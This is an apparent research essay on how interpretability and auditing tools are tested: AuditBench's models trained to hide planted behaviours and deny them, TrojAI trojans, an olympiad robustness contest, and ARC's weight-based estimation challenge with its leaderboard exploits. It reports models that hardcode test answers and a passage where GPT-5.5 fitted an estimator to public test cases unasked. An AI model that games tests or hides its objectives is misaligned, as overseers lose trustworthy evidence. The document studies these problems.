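| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced into the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

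The three best tools are black-box methods. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results. The most useful white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and a form of steering based on confessions. SAEs helped little on any type of model. On models trained from documents with the milder denial training, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by three to four points.

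This is a poor result for the interpretability tools, particularly since the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not interpretability. It counts against the tools as this agent used them, but doesn't show that looking inside a model is no help in audits. The tools did have some successes. One model opposed AI regulation but showed it only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With SAE features, it did so in eight, after seeing several features about regulation and government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

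Some tools brought up good evidence that the agent then wasted, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They identify three causes:

- The agent often ignored the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have used raw text continuation without a helper, it never did.
- Some tools were distracting. Models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them.
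- The agent didn't always draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. Its SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles.

AuditBench scores a tool and an agent together, so a tool could rise in the ranking because of better surrounding software or a stronger agent. The researchers tuned their tools with a simpler test that checked only whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. An organiser could report both scores to show whether the tool had failed to find the evidence or the agent had failed to use it.

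AuditBench would be easy to game as a public leaderboard. The paper lists the 14 behaviours, and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. An entrant could name the same ten behaviours every time, without examining any model, and be right on 40 of the 56 models. That is 71%, 13 points better than the best tool. A newer agent might do something similar by accident if its training data included the paper. All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so the score doesn't measure false alarms. These problems matter little when researchers run every method themselves, but they would have to be fixed before strangers competed for a prize.

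The obvious remedy is to keep the behaviours secret. *AI Interpretability*, a programme page from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, describes a competition that would do this. Red teams will prepare models that deceive users, for example by knowingly giving harmful advice, and blue teams will try to detect the deception without knowing in advance what form it takes. The funder wants blue teams to show that interpretability tools work in practice. The page gives no scoring rule, but a fair one would count false alarms. The red teams would also have to keep inventing behaviours, because each one is no longer secret after its first use.

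### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

In all these exercises, a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that a model picks up by itself, or different in kind. There is good evidence that some planted behaviours have been easier to find. In TrojAI's early language models, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the first word, a tampered model would immediately produce the other two, because the phrase had appeared so often during the tampering. Planting trojans in models that were already trained also changed their weights very little, which helped the methods that compare weights. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training of this kind alters a small and readable part of a model's activations. In the auditing game, a small set of documents explained the whole objective, and real training data may contain no such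 documents.

A planted behaviour can also be harder to find than an accidental flaw, which might not be hidden at all. Marks and colleagues trained their model specifically to hide its objective, and they concede that this may be unrealistic.

The researchers who build these tests mostly accept the objection and limit their claims. Casper and colleagues call trojans a basic sanity check, and use them because the answer is known. Sheshadri and colleagues reply that nobody knows which training method best imitates future models, so auditors should test their tools on many kinds of model. Their results support this. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model (documents and the milder training) and 22.2% with the hardest (conversations and KTO). On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Szablewski and colleagues'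 61 small models, described earlier, also varied widely with the training technique.

This variety makes a test harder to fool, but all 56 models still have behaviours that someone chose and trained in. The evidence that planted and natural flaws have something in common comes from TrojAI, where Reese and colleagues found that ordinary networks develop "natural trojans" when they learn false shortcuts, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted one, and some of the programme's methods can help find it. This makes it more likely that skill at finding planted flaws carries over to natural ones. It also makes the answer key less reliable, because a detector that flags a supposedly clean network may have found a real fault and will still lose a point.

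### Sound and unsound answers to olympiad problems

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge of 2026 grew out of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest in which AI systems solve new competition problems. It uses models that did well there and plants nothing in them. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must say whether the model's success is robust or spurious. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether interpretability can tell sound reasoning from brittle shortcuts in strong models, which a test of final answers cannot do.

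The labels come from behaviour. The organisers change each problem in several ways and check whether the model can still cope. Mathematicians wrote templates for this, so that a program can, for example, change the side lengths of a triangle and compute the new answer. According to Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a report by one team of entrants, the published labels follow this rule:

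Δ = max_φ (a₀ − a_φ)

where a₀ is the model's accuracy on the original problem, which must be 1, and a_φ is its accuracy after changes of type φ. There are seven types, including rewording, new names, typing errors and irrelevant additions. The label is "robust" if Δ is at most 0.10 and "spurious" if it is at least 0.25. The organisers leave out cases in between.

Suppose a model solves the original problem in every attempt, in 95% of attempts when there are typing errors, and in 90% when the names change. In the last type of change, an expert adds a statement that contradicts the rest of the problem, and the model should report that no solution exists. If it does so in only 30% of attempts, Δ is 0.70 and the label is "spurious", regardless of how well it handled the other changes. The released labels are stricter than those in the organisers' July plan, under which a model had to fail on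 most of the altered versions to be labelled "spurious".

The contest changed in other ways between the plan and the test. In May 2026, the contest website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, described pairs of models, one robust and one spurious, from which entrants would pick the robust one. The July plan promised roughly 1,200 training cases, but Ishraq and colleagues had 71 labelled cases, covering 36 problems. The scored validation sets had 14 cases in the track for small models and 21 in the main track, so each case was worth 7.1 and 4.8 points respectively.

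The rules allow entrants to use any signal, including weights, activations, word probabilities and the model's visible behaviour. An entry can therefore win without any interpretability, though the organisers expected that behaviour alone would not be enough. They tested two simple baselines on one model, where guessing would score 50%. A probe on the model's activations scored 58%, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned scored 69%, each with a margin of error of several points. Ishraq and colleagues found that the 58% was the score for the best of the model's layers. The average across layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer without looking at the test cases gave 55.2%.

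### Could an entry win by recognising the model?

If one model were nearly always robust and another nearly always spurious, an entrant could ignore the problem and answer by the model's name. The pairs on the May website might have encouraged this, had the same models kept appearing in the same role. Under the later design each model has some robust cases and some spurious ones, which limits the trick. Ishraq and colleagues measured how well it worked by submitting fixed answers in the track for small models:

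| Answers submitted | Correct out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Spurious for every model | 7 |
| Robust for Qwen, spurious for the rest | 8 |
| Robust for DeepSeek, spurious for the rest | 8 |
| Robust for Skywork, spurious for the rest | 6 |
| Robust for Olmo, spurious for the rest | 6 |

The second row's score is one point higher than the first's, so Qwen had one more robust case than spurious cases. DeepSeek also had one more robust case than spurious cases, while Skywork and Olmo had one fewer. Answering "robust" for every Qwen and DeepSeek case and "spurious" for every Skywork and Olmo case therefore gets nine right. In the main track, fixed answers got 12 of 21 right.

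That is better than nothing, but it probably reflects these 14 cases more than any lasting trait of the models. On the 34 labelled cases for small models, the fixed answers got 18 right, or 53%. Skywork and Olmo were mostly robust in those cases but mostly spurious in the hidden set. An entry that only recognised the model would probably drop towards chance in a final test on new problems.

The table also shows how much scores can reveal about a small hidden set. By combining 17 scores, the team worked out how many cases each model had and narrowed the labels down to two possible patterns. The team disclosed all of this, and the final ranking uses different problems.

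Recognising the problem would help far more than recognising the model, because robustness here seems to depend mostly on the problem. When two of the four small models had a label for the same problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs. The team used this by estimating difficulty with a probe. They had Qwen solve 497 other olympiad problems and recorded how long it reasoned about each. Then they trained probes to predict that length from each model's activations while it read the problem, before it started to answer. If the predicted length was below a threshold, they answered "robust".

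| Method | Small models, hidden (14) | Main track, hidden (21) | Small models, labelled (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer for each model | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of the problem's text | – | 12 | 24 |
| Difficulty probe | 10 | 14 | 28 |

The lead on the hidden sets is one case in the first track and two in the second, which is too small to be conclusive. The lead on the labelled cases is larger, but the team had already used those cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. In a different collection, made up of school competition problems, easier problems were instead more often spurious.

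Even a clear win for this probe would be doubtful evidence of progress in interpretability. The probe reads activations, but the information it extracts is about the problem. A model based only on the words in the problem ranked the 34 labelled cases almost as well, although it was worse at predicting difficulty on new problems. When the team pushed Qwen's activations along the probe's direction, the probe's later readings changed but the length of Qwen's reasoning did not, so this direction may not affect how long Qwen reasons. The team tried only one layer and one strength of push. For the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, the entry used no information from inside the model. The team found that the model would not fit in memory with the contest's published software setup, although the organisers had said in their starter kit that it would. The team instead gave one fixed answer for each of the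 model's three reasoning settings and got seven of 11 right.

Ishraq and colleagues also question what the labels measure. In a sample of olympiad problems from the organisers, the added contradiction decided the label most often, at 43%, while surface changes such as typing errors rarely mattered. The sample had only seven suitable problems, so the figure is rough. If it holds, "spurious" mostly means that a model fails to notice an impossible premise. A model with this weakness could still solve the original problem by sound reasoning.

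Until 15 October, the contest gave each submission many problems at once, so a submission could rank them against each other, for instance by labelling the three most familiar ones spurious. One method that did this got 15 of 21 in the main track. The contest then began giving submissions one problem at a time. With nothing to rank, the method fell back to fixed answers and got 12 of 21. The change suits the contest's stated purpose, since a person who relies on a model's answer to one problem can't wait for a batch of others.

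The final test has 30 to 50 new problems. The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026 and to discuss the methods at a workshop on 11 December.

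## A contest to predict a network's output from its weights

Entrants in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which took entries from May to October 2026, got the weights of a small neural network and had to estimate its average output using a limited amount of computing. Anyone with enough computing power can calculate the correct answer, whereas the organisers of the olympiad contest had to decide what counts as robust reasoning before they could label any cases. The challenge was organised by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests. They offered more than $150,000 in prizes.

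### The task and the score

The networks are simple MLPs with random weights, and nobody trains them. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. In the notation of AIcrowd's contest page, slightly simplified,

h_0 = X

h_l = ReLU(W_l h_(l−1)) for l = 1, …, L

where X is a list of n random numbers from a standard bell curve, W_l holds the weights of layer l, and L is the number of layers. Entrants estimate E[h_L(X)], the average output of each neuron in the last layer over all possible inputs. For one participant, jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, the challenge is to find where mathematical insight can replace raw computing.

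No known formula gives these averages exactly, so the organisers run each network on a huge number of random inputs and average the results. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), this took about 15,000 times as much computing as an entrant could use, and participants worked out that the organisers ran roughly a billion inputs per network.

Entrants submit a program, so the organisers can run every method on new networks, which MIB's organisers can't do. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, they explain that each Phase 1 entry ran on 50 public and 50 private networks. To decide the prizes, they re-run each team's chosen entry on fresh networks, and can generate more if two entries finish close together.

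The score for each network is

score = MSE × max(0.1, C / B)

where MSE is the mean squared error over the last layer's neurons, C is the computing the entry used and B is the budget, both counted in arithmetic operations. Lower is better. An entry that uses half its budget has its error halved, but using less than a tenth brings no further discount. If an entry goes over budget, the grader replaces its answers with zeros.

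AIcrowd's contest page gives the lowest multiplier as 0.5, but the graded results show that it was 0.1. An entry described in *Phase 1 write-up* had a multiplier of 0.169, so the minimum could not have been 0.5. In Phase 2, the results table in *Everything we tried*, by the participant 504aldo, includes a method that used 2.35% of the budget but was scored as if it had used 10%. The warm-up's documentation also gave 0.1. The contest page's example budget is half the size of the warm-up's, so that budget and the 0.5 minimum probably both come from an earlier plan.

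### Why ARC wants such estimates

The average output of a random network isn't useful in itself, but the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a long-term aim of answering questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testers could run the system on many inputs and never see this failure, either because it is rare or because a capable system recognises the test. An estimate calculated from the weights wouldn't depend on seeing the failure first.

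*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how one of ARC's researchers hopes to use such estimates. ARC would monitor a model's training to detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from analysing the weights instead of running the network on many inputs. Estimating the network's average output is a first exercise in this kind of calculation.

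### Sampling and cumulant propagation

The usual way to estimate an average is Monte Carlo sampling. The entrant's program runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. The squared error is about v/N, where v is the variance of a neuron's output across inputs. To halve the typical error, the program needs four times as many samples.

ARC's method, cumulant propagation, instead carries a statistical description of the activations through the network. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the average, the second covers the variances and covariances, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is related to how often extreme values occur. The method works like this:

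1. Start with the input, which has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlations.
2. Calculate the cumulants of each neuron's weighted sum. These follow exactly from the cumulants of the previous layer.
3. Calculate what ReLU does to them. For a bell-shaped sum with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to its left.
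4. Pass the results to the next layer and repeat.

The weights have a variance of 2/n, so a typical neuron in the first layer has a weighted sum with average 0 and variance 2. The formula gives its average output as 0.564. This is exact, whereas a sampler using 10,000 inputs would typically be off by about 0.008.

After the first layer, the sums no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the program also has to track the third cumulant or accept some error. Wider layers help, because a sum of many small contributions is closer to a bell curve. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, at a fixed depth, the best version reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.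 It works less well on deeper networks, and it often ran slower than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the code.

The same work gives some support for the safety argument. Sampling N inputs is almost useless for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than 1 in N. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in N to within 30%.

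### Why more samples don't improve a sampler's score

If each sample costs c operations, N samples cost cN and have a squared error of v/N. As long as the program uses between a tenth and all of its budget,

score = (v/N) × (cN/B) = vc/B

The score of a method that only draws samples doesn't depend on how many it draws. With 6,500 samples instead of 65,000, the error is ten times larger but the multiplier on it is ten times smaller.

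In Phase 1 the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. One sample took 2 × 256² × 32 operations, or about 4.2 million, and the budget of 272 billion would buy about 65,000 of them. A participant called qi_zhang5 measured v as about 0.0405, which predicts a score of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The grader's own plain sampler scored 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. (All scores and errors from here on are in units of 10⁻⁷.)

A sampler can therefore improve its score only by reducing the variance or compute per sample, or by choosing inputs that make the error fall faster than 1/N. Some entrants found that the error fell more slowly than 1/N. When omer_kiraz doubled the number of evenly spread inputs from about 20,000 to 40,000, the error fell by 42% but the score got 15% worse.

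A formula's error stays the same however large the compute budget is, and a formula often uses little enough compute to get the minimum multiplier. A sampler could run about 6,500 inputs and get the same multiplier, so such a formula beats plain sampling only if it is more accurate than an average over about 6,500 samples.

### From the warm-up to Phase 1

The warm-up used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. The leading entries seem to have been variants of ARC's method with the third cumulant. They seem to have combined it with small trained networks that took the cumulants as input and corrected the result. ARC then raised the depth to 32 layers for Phase 1, expecting this to reward a deeper analysis of the weights. But the best entries were mostly variants of sampling, as ARC acknowledged in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

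In the thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry posted measurements that help explain this. They compare a basic formula with plain sampling, using equal compute, on networks of many sizes. That much compute is enough to sample twice as many inputs as the network has neurons per layer. The table converts the results for the contest's three network shapes into the number of samples needed to match the formula's accuracy.

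| Round | Neurons per layer × layers | Formula's error ÷ sampling's error | Formula is worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 0.11 | 4,700 samples |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 1.04 | 500 samples |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 0.12 | 17,000 samples |

The budgets grew with the networks, so a tenth of the budget was enough for about 6,500 plain samples in every round. The basic formula falls a little short of that in the warm-up, where improvements could close the gap, and far short in Phase 1. These figures are rough because they are medians over a limited number of networks. The Phase 1 ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.38, but no value in that range would have made the basic formula competitive.

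The cause is that small errors build up over the 32 layers. The participant hyojun_kwon found that a mistake in the estimated averages passes from layer to layer without shrinking. Tracking more cumulants helped less in deeper networks. Adding the third one cut the error by a factor of 46 at four layers but only 1.3 at 32, according to the forum survey *A technique census of Phase 1*.

### How the samplers improved

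The best documented samplers replaced random inputs with carefully chosen ones. Doubling every number in an input doubles every output of these networks, so a sampler can account for the input's length exactly and only has to average over its direction. In 256 dimensions, mathematicians know how to construct 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions that are as evenly arranged as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two directions from different sets is 1/16 or −1/16. Including the opposite of each direction makes 66,048 inputs.

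skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used this construction to score 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Several other entrants built the same set. They may not have arrived at it independently, because many of them relied heavily on language models, and one participant, andrei_bulzan, suggested that the models had steered people towards similar ideas.

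Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined the directions with a formula. The program runs the chosen inputs through the network and also calculates what the average activations at layer 9 should be. The difference between the calculated and observed averages shows how unrepresentative the inputs were, and the program uses it to correct the final answer. Adding this mechanistic correction to sampling cut the error by about 18%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 26%.

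Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, instead avoided sampling altogether. Pepper, who lists the AI model Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, trained a program on about 500,000 random networks to carry the statistics from layer to layer. The largest learned component used 61% of the computation but turned out to do nothing, and deleting it would have improved the score.

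| Phase 1 method | Public score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Learned method without sampling (Pepper) | 19.5 |
| Calibrated cumulant method (*Phase 1 write-up*) | 10.0 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Structured directions (skye_nygaard) | 1.55 |
| Structured directions with a formula's correction (Team Puffi) | 0.91 |
| Leading public entry (ednacob) | 0.18 |

The last row shows the leader after a final public rescore, in which the organisers removed two entries with far lower scores. Most strong entrants had published nothing about their methods by mid-August. One participant counted 864 submissions that beat his, nearly all undocumented, so the published methods may not be typical of the best ones.

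### Ceilings and theorems

Some participants tested whether better formulas could have caught up by giving their programs the true values of certain quantities, measured with very long sampling runs, and checking how much error remained. No real entry can do this, but the remaining error shows the limit of what a given type of method could achieve. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) collects the results. Pepper found that even with the true averages and covariances at every layer, the squared error would be 8.1, or a score of 0.81 at the lowest charge. The participant trim_qewas put the limit for similar information at 0.55. Adding each neuron's true lopsidedness and tail weight lowered it to 0.08.

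These limits suggest that cumulant methods had a lot of room to improve, if anyone could calculate the cumulants accurately enough at 32 layers. A score of 0.08 would have easily beaten ednacob's 0.18. When trim_qewas published the limits, they seemed to show that no method based on cumulants could reach the top of the leaderboard, but the organisers later removed the two entries that were then at the top.

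Samplers seem to have been closer to their limit, at least those that use the same inputs for every network. The participant kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised network with 32 infinitely wide layers, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions can have an expected error more than about 0.023% below that of the structured set. This holds even if some directions count more than others, as long as none counts negatively. Another participant, ely2sh, proved that, for infinitely wide layers at every depth, equally weighted combinations of perpendicular sets with their opposites have the lowest expected error exactly when every two sets have the even arrangement described above.

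ednacob's entry had a squared error of 0.36 before the multiplier, about a fifth of what the structured directions usually gave, and it used only half the budget. If the result is sound, the method must do something the first theorem doesn't cover, such as adapting the inputs to each network or giving some of them negative weight. In experiments with access to the true answers, weighting the 129 sets differently for each network could cut the error about 5.5-fold, but nobody who published a method had found a way to choose the weights without knowing the answers.

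### Phase 2

For Phase 2, ARC chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. It said it had made them wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive. It kept them deep enough that depth would still be a difficulty.

The change worked. On the new networks, plain sampling would score about 12, while ARC's covariance method scored 3.9 in its basic form. That threefold advantage is close to the prediction in the table of network shapes above. An early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), mixed three parts covariance method with one part sampling and scored 3.0 on a public set of networks. Two weeks later, 504aldo was in tenth place with a cumulant method that scored 0.054, more than 200 times better than plain sampling.

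That method also tracks the third cumulant, which describes every combination of three neurons. Storing it in full would take over a billion entries per layer, so the program stores the contribution of each earlier layer in compressed form. ARC's published version of the calculation would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo first rearranged it to fit. The next big gain came from approximating part of the fourth cumulant as a multiple of the covariance, with one multiplier per layer, which roughly halved the error. After that, the error stayed at about 0.21, and the score improved only because the program went from using about half the budget to a quarter. Another participant who adopted the code changed one constant and improved the score by a further 3.5%, again with no change in accuracy.

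The leaders on 10 September had errors of 0.17 to 0.20 and used about 15% of the budget. 504aldo could not work out how they did it. Entries closed on 17 October, and the organisers were due to announce the winners on 15 November, after re-running the entries on new networks. The Phase 2 scores here predate that re-run and come from the public leaderboard and participants' own tests.

### When a sound score rewards the wrong method

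The samplers that succeeded in Phase 1 did not game the contest. The rules allowed any method, and the structured samplers did the task, which was to estimate an average accurately with little computing. The result was useful to ARC, which had expected the best methods to avoid sampling. ARC learned that this was not true of the methods people could build for such deep networks, and it also learned which network shapes its approach could handle.

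But the samplers' progress does little for ARC's larger aim. Although a better arrangement of 66,000 inputs gives a more accurate average, it will usually miss a failure that happens once in ten million inputs. Advances in analysing weights and advances in choosing inputs both reduce the error in an average, so the score couldn't be used to tell them apart.

To ban sampling, the organisers would have to define what they were banning. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), ARC's researchers acknowledge that "mechanistic" has only an informal definition, which they had hoped to replace with a mathematical test. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any computation with a random input, some mechanistic method estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling. The researchers also conjectured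 that some mechanistic method always does strictly better. The squared error of random sampling with N samples falls as 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so they looked for methods whose squared errors fall fast enough to have a finite sum. If such methods always existed, ARC could have asked AI systems to search for them without defining "mechanistic".

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton and colleagues checked with the proof checker Lean. It very likely rules out the stronger conjecture in general, but not the matching sampling principle. Even without the counterexample, the test would not have excluded the samplers. Hilton and colleagues point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, often pass it without being mechanistic. Several of the Phase 1 samplers used these methods.

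ARC could instead score entrants on a task that sampling does badly. Suppose entrants had to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in ten million inputs. The organisers' billion samples would contain about 100 examples, enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%. An entrant with 65,000 samples would almost certainly see none. Samplers that search for rare cases could still compete, but they would be solving a problem closer to ARC's.

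Changing the shape of the networks was simpler, and it put cumulant methods back in the lead. But it also meant the organisers chose a test that suits the approach they favour, as some researchers have done with planted features for SAEs. ARC can reasonably defend the change because it announced it and explained why in advance, and because large language models are also much wider than they are deep. Still, success in Phase 2 shows only that cumulant methods win on networks of that shape, and the evidence about narrow, deep networks still comes from Phase 1.

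### The case for random networks

A participant objected that trained networks are the real goal and would make a more motivating contest. ARC's researchers agreed about the goal but replied that a contest on trained networks would be harder to design. They said entrants who knew how the organisers train the networks could use a lot of computing in advance to fit a program that predicts the output from the weights, and that this program would be hard to beat with a mechanistic method. Another participant thought this was a real risk. They had trained a transformer to extract strings that a small network had memorised, and the transformer was faster than sampling but slower than an existing search method.

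Using random networks doesn't entirely remove the problem. The leading entries in the warm-up included trained components, and 504aldo fitted the multipliers for the fourth cumulant on public networks. Pepper's result suggests that fitting alone works poorly at 32 layers, since a method trained on half a million networks was three times worse than plain sampling.

ARC also starts with random networks because it believes that their messiness survives training, with more structure on top. Interpretability researchers often explain part of a behaviour and attribute the rest to many small, complicated effects, so nobody can tell whether the explanation covers the important part. If researchers could first account fully for a random network, they could check whether their methods can still do so as training adds structure. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the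 base case. It bases its confidence that the later steps are possible on examples where the matching sampling principle seems to hold, the lack of a convincing counterexample and more philosophical arguments, and it describes the bet as a judgement call.

The base case may be easier than trained networks. ARC's method first assumes that activations roughly follow a bell curve, then corrects for small departures from it. In a trained network, particular departures can matter much more, and the method would need advice about which ones to track. ARC has ideas for supplying that advice but no working method. Some of the contest's best techniques may be even harder to transfer. The structured directions, for example, rely on inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true of sentences or photographs.

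A random network also hasn't learned anything, so it has no mechanism of the kind entrants look for in other contests. Under the narrower definition ARC accepts, researchers understand a network if they can use its weights to answer specific questions about it. This kind of understanding is much easier to score, but a method that wins on random networks may not be useful on trained ones. The organisers could get some early evidence on this by running each final entry on a few trained networks and publishing the results without counting them towards the ranking. Entrants would then have little reason to fit their predictors to those networks.

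## How that contest was gamed and what the organisers changed

The score in ARC's contest combined an entry's error with how much computing it used. Entrants could therefore improve their scores without a better method, by learning about the particular test networks or by doing more computing than the organisers counted. Both happened in Phase 1. AIcrowd confirmed some of this, and participants inferred the rest from public results.

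### Fitting to the public networks

Only the 50 public networks counted towards the Phase 1 leaderboard, not the 50 hidden ones. A team could submit 50 times a day, which allowed 2,700 attempts at the same networks over the 54 days of Phase 1.

AIcrowd confirmed in its *Phase 1 update* (2026) that some entries were "clearly overfitting to the public MLPs, including their IDs and names", but didn't say how many. For example, a program can recognise a network by its name and switch to settings that worked well on it in earlier submissions. AIcrowd allowed this but warned that the gains probably wouldn't carry over to the final ranking. jamesrahenry, a contestant who wrote about the contest, had the impression that a fair number of entrants worked only on the public networks, and that some used hundreds of submissions to do so.

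A participant called marius_binner found a suspicious entry and described it in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. The entry's compute use varied across the public networks but was exactly the same on every hidden one. Compute use should vary on both sets if a program adapts to each network, and on neither if it follows a fixed procedure. The most likely explanation is that the program recognised the public networks and treated them differently. AIcrowd replied with an explanation of how the final ranking would work but did not say whether the suspicion was correct.

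In another case, according to jamesrahenry's survey of Phase 1 methods, the participant violeta reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fitted an estimator to the public test cases without being asked. A second language model caught this when it checked GPT-5.5's work. The organisers publish networks with their answers in AIcrowd's *WhestBench 2026* (2026) so that entrants can develop methods on them, and fitting a few constants to this data is normal. But if violeta had also used the same data to judge the estimator, the score would have improved and violeta could not have told whether the method was any better.

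### Whether the public networks were too easy

Another participant, keenanpepper, suspected that the 50 leaderboard networks were easier than they should have been, and checked by comparing their average difficulty with that of each of 20,000 random samples from the larger published set. Only 0.19% of the samples were as easy. jamesrahenry adds that the hard networks missing from the leaderboard accounted for about 36% of the total error in the full set.

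The evidence for this comes only from participants. It is fairly strong, although people who spend weeks looking for oddities in a contest will find some by chance. It doesn't show whether the organisers were unlucky or chose the 50 networks in a way that left out hard cases. Either way, a method that did well on easy networks and badly on hard ones would have ranked too high.

The problem seems to have disappeared in Phase 2. In Phase 1, the hardest network was 16.7 times as hard as the median one, so an average over 50 networks depended heavily on how many hard ones it included. Phase 2 used wider, shallower networks, and the ratio was only 1.9. A participant's post, *"Unusually easy leaderboard set" effect is gone*, reports that about 15% of random samples were as easy as the new leaderboard set, so the set was not unusually easy.

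### Errors in the compute meter

AIcrowd promised on its contest page that algorithm design would decide the winner, "not hardware or implementation tricks". To make this possible, it wrote flopscope, a substitute for the numerical library NumPy that counts the arithmetic a program does. Flopscope assigns a count to each operation, and if that count is too low, a program can do more arithmetic than flopscope records. Halving the arithmetic counted for each sample halves a plain sampler's score.

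Early in Phase 1, the meter counted 64-bit arithmetic the same as 32-bit arithmetic, although a 64-bit number has room for two shorter ones. For example, to double both 12 and 34, someone can write them as one number, 120,034, double it to get 240,068, and read off 24 and 68. Entrants used the same idea to get two results from each operation the meter counted.

Moving data was also free. In June, AIcrowd had decided to bill for computation on values and not for moving them around. Entrants responded by calculating large tables in advance and looking results up in them at no charge. AIcrowd confirmed that "many submissions" had used each of these gaps, and it changed the prices on 24 July:

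| Operation | Old charge | New charge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply two 64-bit numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Multiply two complex numbers (32-bit parts) | 1 | 6 |
| Copy a value | 0 | 1 |
| Look up or sort a value | 0 | 4 |

Participants found other errors themselves. The meter's function for solving systems of linear equations could solve many systems in one call but counted the operations for only one. In *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve*, the participant williawa showed that the meter counted 145 million operations whether the function solved 40 batches or one. Samplers could use this error to run 40 batches of inputs with only one counted, by rewriting the multiplication in each layer as a system of equations. williawa said that the entry then in first place used this trick and asked how to withdraw that entry, which suggests that it was williawa's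 own.

AIcrowd reproduced the error, fixed it and rescored the affected entries. It did not allow entries to be withdrawn, so the inflated scores stayed on the leaderboard until the rescoring. One participant complained that nobody could tell whether a score of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ was outside the top 20 or the best legitimate score. That uncertainty is harmful even if the final ranking is right, because entrants use the leaderboard to decide which methods to pursue.

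Another participant, mliston, found that the meter counted the multiplications but not the additions in one unusual shape of calculation. The error roughly doubled the computing an entry could do. mliston used it in an entry that reached eleventh place, then publicly declared the score invalid, told the organisers and left the entry out of the final evaluation. In the same week, qi_zhang5 published an audit that found no undercounting in the meter's standard operations, but it didn't cover the shape mliston had used.

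### Computing outside the meter

Phase 1 entrants could also bundle their own numerical code, which flopscope couldn't count. The organisers charged for it by time:

C = F + λR

Here C is the total charge, F the number of operations the meter counted, R the seconds a program spent outside the meter, and λ a fixed rate of 100 billion operations per second. AIcrowd meant R to cover housekeeping, such as arranging data between calculations, and set λ to about the speed of one processor core. But the grading machine gave each program 16 virtual processors, equivalent to eight physical cores.

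One participant estimated that a core running well-optimised code does 150 to 200 billion operations per second. Eight cores would therefore do 1.2 to 1.6 trillion, or 12 to 16 times what the organisers counted. AIcrowd confirmed that some participants had bundled compiled libraries specifically to exploit this, and that some were in effect running large samplers without those operations being counted. However, the vast majority of entries in a random selection it checked were unaffected.

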